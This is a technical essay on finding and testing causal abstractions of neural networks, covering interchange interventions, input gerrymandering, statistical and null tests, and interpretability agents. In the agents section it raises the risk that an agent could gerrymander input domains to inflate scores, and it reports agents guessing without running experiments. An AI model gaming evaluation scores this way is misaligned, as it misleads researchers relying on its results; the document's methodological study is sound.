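#### Models that the score cannot separate

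As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, the inner search trains a map using only the high-level model's predicted outputs, not its variables, rules or graph. It therefore can't distinguish two models that predict the same outputs for every sampled swap of a variable.

Candidate models with identical predictions could share one map search, which would save computation because many mutations change only how a rule is written. A population of 50 models over 40 generations gives 2,000 candidates. Without sharing, searching three layers with three random starts per layer would take 18,000 map searches, or 300 hours at one minute each.

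Two high-level models can get the same accuracy on a sample even when they differ in a way that matters. Suppose one model computes $B_1$ as "$A_1$ equals $A_2$" and another as "$A_1$ is at least $A_2$". The two rules differ only when $(A_1, A_2)$ is (1,0), so both models get the same accuracy if the sample doesn't include that pair. The researcher can reduce this risk by having the program look for inputs on which the leading models disagree and adding them to the sample. The researcher could then evaluate the leading models using causal abstraction error with its faithfulness test, with the list of exempt variables fixed in advance.

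#### A trial on networks with known programs

The natural first trial would use networks whose algorithm is already known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two collections of RASP programs, one of 121 programs written by GPT-4 and one of 86 programs with compiled transformers. Compiled networks store their variables unusually neatly, so a search might succeed on them and fail on trained ones. The paper also describes a way to convert compiled transformers into ones with weights like those from ordinary training, which would make the trial harder and more realistic.

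A search that ignored the interior could still recover a correct program from one such network. A better test would be to compile two different programs for the same task, such as two ways of sorting a list, and run the search on both networks. If it returns the same program for both, the outputs and the size penalty are determining the result. If it returns the right program for each, it must be using the networks' interiors.

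## Search guided by people and by language-model agents

An evolutionary search changes its high-level models at random. A person who looks at the failed interventions can often make a better change, because the failures tend to have something in common. In a search guided by a person, the person proposes a high-level model, a program such as distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a map between the model and the network, and the person uses the failures to revise the model. The revision can change the algorithm or limit it to the inputs where it works. Limiting the inputs is easier, but it can raise the score without improving the explanation.

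### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They wrote seven high-level models, each with one interior variable that holds one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. The model with the full sum is trivial because its variable is the answer.

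DAS located the three separate numbers up to layer 4, and only the full sum at layer 11. Between those layers, every non-trivial model matched the network on some swaps and failed on others. The models for $X+Y$ and for $Z$ did best, probably because GPT-2's attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so $X$ is available when it processes $Y$ but $Z$ is not.

Pîslar and colleagues suspected that the network is at different stages of the sum for different inputs, so they built combined models, which divide the inputs into groups and apply a different simple model to each. In their illustration, the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first if $X$ is at most 3, adds $Y$ and $Z$ first if $X$ is 4 to 6, and follows the trivial model otherwise. They call the share of inputs outside the trivial model the strength of the hypothesis, which is 60% in this example.

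The method chooses the groups by first running every pair of inputs through every simple model's map, in both directions. For each simple model, a greedy procedure then ranks the inputs by how many successful swaps they take part in and adds them to a group while the group's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stays above a threshold. The procedure assigns the largest group to its model and repeats on the remaining inputs.

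This produces a trade-off, because a higher threshold leaves more inputs to the trivial model. At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1, but there was no difference at 0.8.

The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. Here Pîslar and colleagues compared variables from two algorithms. One works from the inside out, and the other first moves the outer negation inwards by De Morgan's laws. These are the results at layer 10:

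| Models | Inputs covered at an IIA of 100% | Inputs covered at an IIA of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single models | 50% or less | all |
| $X$ combined with $X'$ (the value of $X$ after its own negation, if any) | 75% | all |
| Negation on $X$ combined with $V$ (the value of $X$ after both negations) | 88% | all |

These figures are less impressive when compared with those of an idle map, one whose swaps never affect the network. In half of the 64 inputs, $X$ can't affect the answer because the other side decides it, as in "X and false". The algorithm predicts no change for any swap among these 32 inputs, so an idle map passes all of them and covers 50%. A second model with an idle map can cover the 16 remaining inputs that share one value of its variable, bringing the total to 75%. Over all pairs of inputs, an idle map has an IIA of 75%, so a threshold of 80% is a very weak test.

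The maps for $X$ and $X'$ have the coverage that idle maps would give, though this doesn't show that they were idle. The 88% is better evidence, because two idle maps with one group each can't exceed 75%. The addition task is also a harder test, since a single idle map could cover only 10% of its inputs perfectly.

### Sorting inputs by where the abstraction holds

Li and colleagues use the groups to find out what is wrong with a hypothesis. Their procedure has four steps:

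1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a map for one high-level variable, with DAS or a similar method.
3. Draw a graph that links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Then search greedily for a large group, or "bucket", in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

They tested it on the network described earlier, which answers "true" if two conditions both hold or a third one does. They began with a model that had only the final answer and no interior steps, and applied the procedure at the early location that partly matches the answer. The procedure split the inputs into two buckets, those where the first two conditions both hold and those where they don't. Swaps worked within each bucket and mostly failed between buckets.

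This fits a location that stores only the third condition. If each condition holds half the time, such a location would give an IIA of 81%, close to the observed 78%. Li and colleagues therefore added a variable for "the first two conditions both hold". DAS found an almost perfect match for this variable at another location and a partial match at an earlier one. Sorting the inputs again at the earlier location separated out the first condition. The search thus recovered the whole formula in two rounds, starting from only the answer, although the researchers already knew the formula and could recognise its parts.

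The second case used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The good bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, which matches a weakness earlier researchers had found by hand. A classifier using only the statement's position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, while one using features of the network's activations reached 98%.

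In the third case, DAS was trained to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B and reached an IIA of only 14.3%. The procedure found buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace keeps a coarse distinction between languages. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a map whose interventions have no effect would score 100% in that bucket. The high IIA within the buckets therefore doesn't show that the subspace holds any information about language.

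### Gerrymandering the input domain

A search that is allowed to choose its inputs can make a bad candidate abstraction look perfect by selecting only the inputs for which the swaps happen to succeed. This is like drawing an electoral district around the voters who favour one party.

The three-gate circuit gives an extreme case. If a search assigns $B_1$ to a unit that has no effect, the IIA is 50% over all pairs of inputs. But the 16 inputs can be divided into the eight whose first pair matches and the eight whose first pair differs. $B_1$ is constant within each group, so the circuit correctly predicts that a swap within the group changes nothing. The IIA is therefore 100% in both groups, although together they cover every input.

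Adding sub-models has a similar effect. Each new model gets the inputs that suit it. A combined model makes no prediction for swaps between groups, because its variable has no value on inputs outside its group. In the illustration with 60% strength, the two non-trivial groups contain 300 inputs each, but swaps within them make up only 18% of all ordered pairs. Counting the inputs covered can therefore greatly overstate how much the hypothesis predicts.

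The main safeguard is to fix the rule for selecting inputs before scoring any of them. The greedy procedure of Pîslar and colleagues instead picks inputs by their scores and reports the accuracy on those same inputs, which is reasonable for exploration. To support a claim, the researcher has to look at the resulting groups, write down a rule, and score the rule on fresh inputs. The classifier in the method of Li and colleagues is a step toward this.

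The rule should also depend only on the input, as in "the question is about one of the first three statements or the last". Anyone can then apply it to a new prompt without running the network, and can argue about whether it makes sense. A rule based on the network's activations may fit better, as it did in Gemma, but it can amount to "the explanation applies whenever the network is in a state where it applies". I would look at both rules but include only the input rule in the explanation.

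Researchers should report coverage alongside accuracy, counting both inputs and pairs of inputs, and should also report the score of an idle map on the same group. The count should include inputs that they removed because the network got them wrong.

### Rival accounts of how Llama counts months

Feucht and colleagues kept the inputs fairly broad and changed the algorithm instead. Language models store months and weekdays as points on a circle, and small transformers trained on modular addition compute with periodic features. These findings suggest that Llama-3.1-8B may find the month six months after August by rotating around a circle of twelve. Alternatively, as described earlier, it may compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

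These are the best IIAs that DAS reached on test pairs for the three variables at layer 18:

| Task | Starting point | Number to add | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

High scores here don't favour either account, because both have the same three variables. The accounts differ over whether the network ever represents the sum before it wraps around. "One month after February" and "seven months after August" both give March, but the sums are 3 and 15.

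Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped the result between tasks. Patching from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt made Llama output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never output a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, led to different numbers, which rotation around a circle of twelve can't explain. In the other direction, patching from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February, and such swaps worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

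Other evidence supports this conclusion. Llama correctly answers every question that stays within the calendar year but only 55% of those that go past December, whereas a rotation should be equally accurate on both. Probes detected no reliable circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had appeared. Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that respond with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

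The base-10 account held up, at least for this model and these questions, though it is still unknown how Llama converts 14 to February. The test was somewhat lenient because DAS used only questions that Llama answered correctly, about 188 of 288 for months. Every excluded question passes December, and those are the questions on which the two accounts differ most. The swaps into addition partly make up for this, because they recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases even for month questions that Llama got wrong.

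A bigger concern is that Feucht and colleagues changed the numbering of weekdays after seeing the results. With Monday as 1, the swaps between weekdays and addition were off by four, so they renumbered Monday as 5. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, and they say they have no good explanation for that numbering. The months needed no such adjustment, so they are the stronger evidence.

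### What language-model agents can do

A language model with access to code can replace the person in this loop. Researchers have mostly tested such agents on a narrower task, in which the agent receives the relevant parts of a network and must explain what each one does.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. The right answers come from the programs that the transformers were trained to implement. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, writes an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test refutes it, up to three times. They ran it with four language models:

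| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right category of role, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

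Always guessing the most common category would score 44%. The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, so most of the problems arose in testing. In one case the agent claimed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to disable one neuron and patch the component at the spam words, which would not test whether the component uses earlier words. Code often failed because array shapes didn't match or positions were off by one. If HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, even without support.

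The scores also depend less on experiments than one would hope. Without the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It matched HyVE's rate of correct descriptions (76.7%) but intervened on the network in only 15 tasks. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

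On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged 8 of Claude's 10 descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini's descriptions were the best on the benchmark, but here they often presented signals that correlate with the answer as causes of it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, and newer models probably make fewer coding errors than these did.

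Published circuits are a less reliable test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of six circuits by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with human explanations. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component but did only about as well as a single prompt containing a fixed set of experimental results. Claude could also recite the published circuit for indirect object identification, down to individual attention heads, without running any experiments, and it guessed an algorithm close to the published one for another circuit.

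Performance on the memorised circuit fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the experimental results, so memory wasn't the whole explanation. The human answers were also sometimes wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Some evidence favours repeated testing. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that an agent that tests competing explanations of single features improves on one-shot labels. However, single features are a simpler target than an algorithm with several variables.

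None of these agents had to produce a high-level model and a map that pass interchange interventions, but their weaknesses suggest how to divide the work for one that does. The agent could write each hypothesis as a small program, while fixed code trains the map, chooses the swaps and computes the scores. The agent would then propose hypotheses, which these agents do more reliably than they design tests. It also shouldn't choose which inputs count, because it could gerrymander the domain much faster than a person.

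### How much human judgement protects

People bring knowledge that isn't built into the score. Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, or that a carry is worth 3, although maps for both did well in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. A person would also be suspicious of a rule that selects 37 unrelated inputs. Such judgments rule out many gerrymandered candidates without extra computation.

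But a plausible candidate can be false, and familiarity can mislead researchers. Rotation was the obvious explanation of month arithmetic, and a team that believed it could have taken the high scores for the starting month, the number to add and the result as confirmation. Likewise, the combined models for addition can only use the seven stages that Pîslar and colleagues thought of. If GPT-2 adds in some unfamiliar way, a mixture of those stages might still fit fairly well.

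Language-model agents probably share this bias, because they learned from the same literature. Agreement between a researcher and an agent is therefore weak evidence. Methods that start from the network, such as decompiling it into a program, can produce candidate algorithms that neither would propose.

Human knowledge seems most useful when it supplies competing accounts of what the network computes. Before running the search, a researcher can write down at least two accounts and an intervention for which they predict different results. For example, the sums 3 and 15 distinguish the two accounts of months. If the researcher has only one account, the same knowledge mostly makes it easier to accept a good score.

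## Testing a candidate on interventions and inputs the search did not use

A search reports the best of many candidates, so its winner's score is weaker evidence than the same score for a hypothesis that someone wrote down in advance. Suppose that 10,000 candidates each predict 80% of all possible interventions correctly, and that the search scores each one on its own random sample of 100. Most scores will fall within a few points of 80%, but the best will usually be 93% or 94%. The winner will score about 80% on another 100 interventions, because its higher score was due only to luck.

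Candidates in a real search resemble one another, so 10,000 of them have fewer than 10,000 independent chances to score well by luck. But a gradient method fits its map to the interventions it trains on, which can inflate the score further. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the field's statistics, notes that when several explanations fit the data, the chance of picking a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set searched.

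A pass mark has the same problem. A wrong candidate that errs on 5% of interventions passes 30 random ones with probability $0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$. If a search screens 10,000 such candidates, about 2,100 pass. To bring the expected number of false passes among $N$ candidates below $\delta$, each candidate has to pass

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

interventions, where $p$ is the share on which a wrong candidate errs. With $\delta=0.01$, this gives:

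| Candidates tested | Share of interventions with an error | Interventions per candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 135 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 360 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2,757 |

The number of interventions needed depends much less on the number of candidates than on how rare the error is. The test also takes less computation than the table indicates, because the program can drop a candidate at its first failure. A candidate that errs on 5% of interventions fails after about 20 on average, so eliminating 10,000 such candidates takes roughly 200,000 interventions instead of 2.7 million.

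The calculation holds only for interventions that the search did not use. If the search kept modifying its candidates until they passed a particular set of 30, passing those 30 is no evidence for the candidates. The researcher should freeze the candidates and then draw new interventions. If a candidate fails and the researcher goes back to improve it, the test set has become part of the search, so it makes sense to reserve another set for a final test.

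Requiring a perfect record would also reject useful approximations. A candidate that errs on 1% of interventions has only a 7% chance of passing 270 without a failure. A researcher who would accept that error rate could use 800 interventions and allow up to 13 failures. A candidate with a 1% error rate would then pass about 97% of the time, while the expected number of false passes among 10,000 candidates with a 5% error rate would be 0.004.

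### How many interventions it takes to expose an error

Méloux and colleagues repeated their comparison of intact and broken explanations at a range of sample sizes to measure how many interventions are needed to detect a broken one with causal abstraction error (CAE). On most systems, the test's power (its chance of detecting the difference) was close to 100% by 30 interventions.

The simulated gas needed more interventions because the molecular simulation is itself noisy. With noise added to the gene network, top-down sampling needed 25 to 30 interventions and bottom-up sampling needed more. For the XOR leak, statistical power rose with the sample size only when CAE included the faithfulness test.

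These results don't show that 30 interventions are enough to certify a candidate. A sample of 30 has a 95% chance of catching an error only if the error appears on at least about 10% of interventions, and many of the broken explanations tested, such as the ranking program with its comparison reversed, are wrong far more often. The tests also compared repeated scores of a broken explanation with repeated scores of a correct one, but someone running a search has no correct version to compare with.

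An experiment with compiled transformers is more relevant to a search because it varies how often the error appears. Méloux and colleagues compiled the ranking program for lists of 2 to 15 items. Their wrong explanation gives the first item the highest rank when it is actually the smallest, and is right otherwise. The error therefore appears with probability $1/\ell$ in a random list of $\ell$ different items. They state that 95% power takes about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions, and the number they measured grows almost linearly with $\ell$, with or without the faithfulness test.

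They call the figure of 2.5 an analytic calculation but don't show it. If each intervention reveals the error independently with probability $1/\ell$, then $n$ interventions all miss it with probability $(1-1/\ell)^n$, so

$$n_{95\%}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/\ell)}$$

Finding the error 95% of the time takes $2.2\,\ell$ interventions for lists of two items, $2.5\,\ell$ for three and $2.9\,\ell$ for fifteen, approaching $3\,\ell$ for long lists. The published figure is about right for short lists and a little low for long ones. For fifteen items it gives 38 interventions, which find the error 93% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 44.

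The number of interventions needed to detect an error is inversely proportional to how often the error appears. It doesn't depend on the network's depth or width, although each intervention takes longer on a bigger network. This matters because a search tends to keep candidates whose errors are rare. After 30 interventions, 21% of the candidates that err on 5% of interventions remain, compared with 86% of those that err on 0.5%.

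Even the final test leaves some uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a single number, although both the sampling of pairs and the search for the map involve chance. An IIA of 90% on 100 fresh pairs is compatible with a true value from about 83% to 94%. The range is wider if the same few inputs recur in many pairs.

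### Looking for counterexamples

If an error appears on one intervention in a million, finding it with 95% probability requires testing about three million random interventions. A program that searches for counterexamples could need far fewer.

Testing a candidate is easiest when there is a rival high-level model. Both models are small, so a program can compare their predictions on millions of swaps without running the network, then run the network only where they disagree. In the ranking example, this comparison immediately finds that the two formulas disagree on a list whose first item is the smallest. One run on that list settles which formula is right, while random sampling might take dozens of runs.

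Without a rival, the program can use the network's output to search for failures. It starts with a pair of inputs on which the candidate's prediction is correct and measures how strongly the output favors the predicted answer. It then changes one word or value at a time, keeping the changes that reduce this measure, until the prediction fails or no change reduces it further. It could also cover every combination of values of the high-level variables, including those that random sampling rarely produces.

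Researchers have used counterexamples from ordinary inputs, for example to extract automata from recurrent networks. For interventions inside a network, Méloux and colleagues list adaptive sampling as future work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing the questions that would most reduce uncertainty about the explanation, but doesn't test the idea either.

An active search that can set activations to any value will probably find failures in states that no input produces. Taking every inserted value from a real source input avoids the worst cases. The share of failures among deliberately chosen pairs also doesn't estimate the error rate, which still requires a random sample.

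### Which inputs to hold out

New interventions on inputs the search already used test a candidate only partially. For example, 100 inputs form 10,000 ordered pairs of base and source. If the researcher holds out a random fifth of the pairs, nearly every input still appears in training, and a map that memorises a separate code for each input could pass. A better method is to divide the inputs first and form pairs within each part.

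Other splits test broader claims:

| New in the test | What a failure suggests | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of familiar inputs | The map fits the training pairs only | A separate code for each input |
| Inputs made of familiar words | The map treats inputs individually | A map tied to those words |
| Words, names or sentence templates | The map relies on particular wording | A parasite feature that generalises |
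| Language, format or version of the task | The network may work differently there | An error shared by all the versions |
| Swaps of several variables at once | The variables' locations interfere | Influence from unmapped variables |

The non-linear maps for Pythia failed on new names, while the map that made a review's topic control its sentiment passed on new words. A map must therefore generalise to new words to support most claims, but it may still be a parasite if it does.

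If a candidate fails on new words, the map or the high-level algorithm could be wrong. The researcher can first check whether the network still solves the task with those words, since an algorithm that solves it can't describe a network that doesn't. If the network does solve it, the researcher can train a new map from the same class on the new words, at the same place in the network. If the new map works, the algorithm may be right and the old map was too specific. If it fails, either the algorithm or the assumed location is wrong for those words.

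Failing on a new version of the task is less damaging to a candidate. A network may judge prices in dollars by checking them against two limits but use a different method for prices in lira. The candidate could still be right about dollars, but the researcher should then restrict the claim to dollar prices.

### Predicting the network's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A candidate that describes how the network gets its right answers should also help predict when the network will give wrong ones. This is one form of the prediction that Geiger and colleagues expect of a good explanation.

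Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ran such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took high-level models that earlier research had proposed and verified for five tasks: indirect object identification, the price-range task, factual recall, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP. They located the high-level variables with distributed alignment search (DAS) on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the right answer but made Llama less accurate, such as adding typos, translating names or inserting distracting text.

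Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
2. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt and record the located variable.
3. Swap that value into each of several ordinary prompts.
4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the high-level model predicts.

If the swaps usually work, the variable probably has a usable value on the unfamiliar prompt, so the method predicts a correct answer. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it needs an extra run for every ordinary prompt.

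For comparison, Huang and colleagues used the model's confidence in its output, and a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured success by AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are results for one change per task:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
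| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price ranges, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased template | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

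Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested, and its average was 13.84% above that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on ordinary prompts, and for multiple-choice questions the model's confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79), probably because the high-level model describes only the format of the questions, not how to answer them.

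Part of the advantage comes from extracting the answer from the model's text, as the version that produced the figures for price ranges and UnlearnHP does. A version that uses only the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.62 and 0.66 on the same changes, no better than confidence.

A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of probe at the last token and at the location of the causal variable, which in some tasks is also the last token. The probe on the causal variable did better for six of the ten changes, by 2 to 22 points, and about the same for the other four. This supports the idea that features the network uses remain informative when the inputs change.

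In the same experiment, locations with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes those variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Poor prediction therefore doesn't prove that a candidate is wrong, because the network may make its mistakes after computing the variable.

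The study doesn't show whether false candidates predict badly, because all of its high-level models already had support from earlier work. Repeating it with candidates known to be false, such as the false rules for the carry, would show whether prediction can separate real variables from spurious ones. I would want that result before using prediction to decide which candidates a search should accept.

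### Null tests

A null test runs the whole procedure on a case where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

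The paper gives a similar example with BERT. It recorded the activations of a randomly initialized BERT on 300 film reviews and tested whether any of their principal components correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several did at the usual 5% level, as one would expect when checking many components in every layer. A correction for multiple tests would remove such findings. But a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, which is harder to attribute to luck. Random weights still carry information about the words into the activations, so information about sentiment can be present without any training. Comparing a trained network's probe accuracy with a random network's, rather than with chance, would reveal this.

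#### An untrained network

The most obvious null test for a causal abstraction is to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. The earlier results with flexible non-linear maps would fail this test, because those maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained language models.

Besides untrained networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partially trained checkpoints, shuffled labels, random rotations of the activations, and networks in which only one block gets new random weights. These nulls test different things. Randomising one block, for example, tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Random rotations need some care with DAS, because if the program undoes the rotation before the run continues, DAS can find the same variable in the rotated coordinates, and the null will score as well as the original.

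Comparison with an untrained network is also a weak test for parasite features. The false rules for the carry worked by exploiting directions that a trained Llama uses to produce its answers. A random network may have no such directions, so a spurious mapping could still score much higher on the trained network than on the random one.

#### A nonsense algorithm

The second null keeps the trained network and changes the algorithm. It is based on the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for probes in 2019. In a control task, each word gets a random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on parts of speech, its success with parts of speech is weak evidence about the network.

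A good control for interventions should make the same number of predictions of each kind as the real algorithm. In the three-gate circuit, for example, the answer reverses when a swap changes the value of $B_1$ and otherwise stays the same. Because $B_1$ is 1 on eight of the 16 inputs, the researcher can build a control by labeling eight randomly chosen inputs 1 and the rest 0, then predicting a reversal whenever base and source have different labels. Like the real algorithm, this control agrees with the network on all ordinary runs and predicts a reversal for half of all pairs.

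The real algorithm and the random-label control should both be tested on new pairings of inputs that the search used. Testing on unseen inputs would make the control far too easy to beat, because nothing could predict their random labels. A wide layer can often separate a few dozen inputs under any labelling, in which case a high score for the real algorithm means little.

#### Beating both

The real result should clearly beat both nulls, since each can miss a problem that the other reveals. For a fair comparison, the null searches need the same class of maps, training budget and freedom to select the best result. If the researcher reports the best real result across 32 layers and three random starts, they should do the same for each null. This automatically accounts for the number of places searched.

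Several null runs allow a standard significance test. If the real score beats all $B$ random nulls of one kind, the p-value is the smallest possible, $1/(B+1)$, so 20 nulls are enough to get below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says such tests take little compute, which is true when each null needs only a forward pass, but for DAS, 20 nulls require 20 more searches. Someone who makes ten claims and corrects for that number needs about 200 nulls for each claim. It seems sensible to run one or two nulls early, when they can still show that the class of maps is too flexible, and to run the full set only for the final candidates.

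A statistically significant result can also be weak evidence for the candidate. If the candidate reaches an IIA of 97% and the nonsense algorithms all score between 94% and 96%, the p-value will be small, but most of the 97% comes from the flexibility of the map. The gap between the candidate's score and the nonsense scores is more informative than either the p-value or the candidate's score alone. Even a wide gap shows only that the candidate is better than nonsense, because a wrong algorithm whose variables resemble the correct ones could beat random labels just as easily.

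## Choosing among several abstractions that all pass

Fresh interventions and null tests remove candidates that succeeded by luck or through a flexible map, but several may remain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation of a network, partly because every network has two abstractions that satisfy the consistency condition but explain nothing.

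### Two abstractions that explain nothing

The network itself is one of the abstractions that pass. If each neuron gets its own high-level variable, the two routes in the consistency condition are the same computation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100%, causal abstraction error (CAE) is zero, and the faithfulness test has no unmapped variables to disturb. But this model is as hard to interpret as the network. Beckers and Halpern note that in explainable AI, the only available causal model is often too complicated for humans to understand.

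The other abstraction is a table of answers, which lists the network's inputs and outputs with no variables in between and so leaves every hidden layer unmapped. Only inputs can be swapped, and each swap produces another input whose answer is already in the table. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they identify the components responsible for a behaviour and so clarify how to change it, but a table of answers identifies no components.

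A limit on size rules out the network itself. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that a fully explicit description of a network should not generally count as informative about its algorithm. It calls an algorithm $A$ for a program $P$ succinct if

$$\mathrm{size}(A)\le f(\mathrm{size}(P))$$

where $f$ sets the required compression. If $f$ is the square root, for example, a network of size seven billion needs an algorithm of size 84,000 or less. The definition leaves the choice of $f$ open.

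The faithfulness test rules out the table of answers, because disturbing the hidden layers changes the network's output. However, the table passes if the test exempts layers that lie between two mapped layers, as an earlier section suggested, because every hidden layer lies between the inputs and the output. The fitness function for evolutionary search has a similar gap, since it takes a minimum over interior variables and the table has none. The program should therefore give any model without interior variables the lowest possible score.

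A search that also chooses how to read the outputs can find a third kind of trivial solution. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, point out that merging everything into one variable with a single value gives zero error, because both routes always end in the same state. They add a weighted penalty for information loss, measured as the difference between the low-level distribution and the one that can be reconstructed from the high-level model. In their example, a model of smoking and cancer that omits environmental stress has zero consistency error but an information loss of about 0.44. The penalty discourages merging everything into one value, but it doesn't discourage using the whole network as its own abstraction, which loses no information. For neural networks, it is simpler to fix the readouts of the inputs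 and output before the search.

### How many explanations a small network allows

Ruling out the extremes can still leave many candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough for a computer to check all or nearly all of the possibilities. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

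The circuit-first search found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. Each part's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search started from a formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that gave its interior variables an IIA of 100%. It tried only two formulas and found 159 mappings, with some for each formula. In a second network of the same size, four of 56 possible formulas had a perfect mapping.

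As hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

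The circuit-first counts overstate the problem because that search makes no interventions. For example, one of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues list has 24 readings. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two neurons before its output. One reading treats the output as "not $P$", and another treats it as "$Q$ and not $P$". These differ only when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which happens on none of the four inputs. But a single interchange intervention can make both 0 by copying $P$ from the run on (0,1), where $P$ is 0, into the run on (1,1), where $Q$ is 0. The two readings predict different outputs for this intervention, so its result eliminates one of them.

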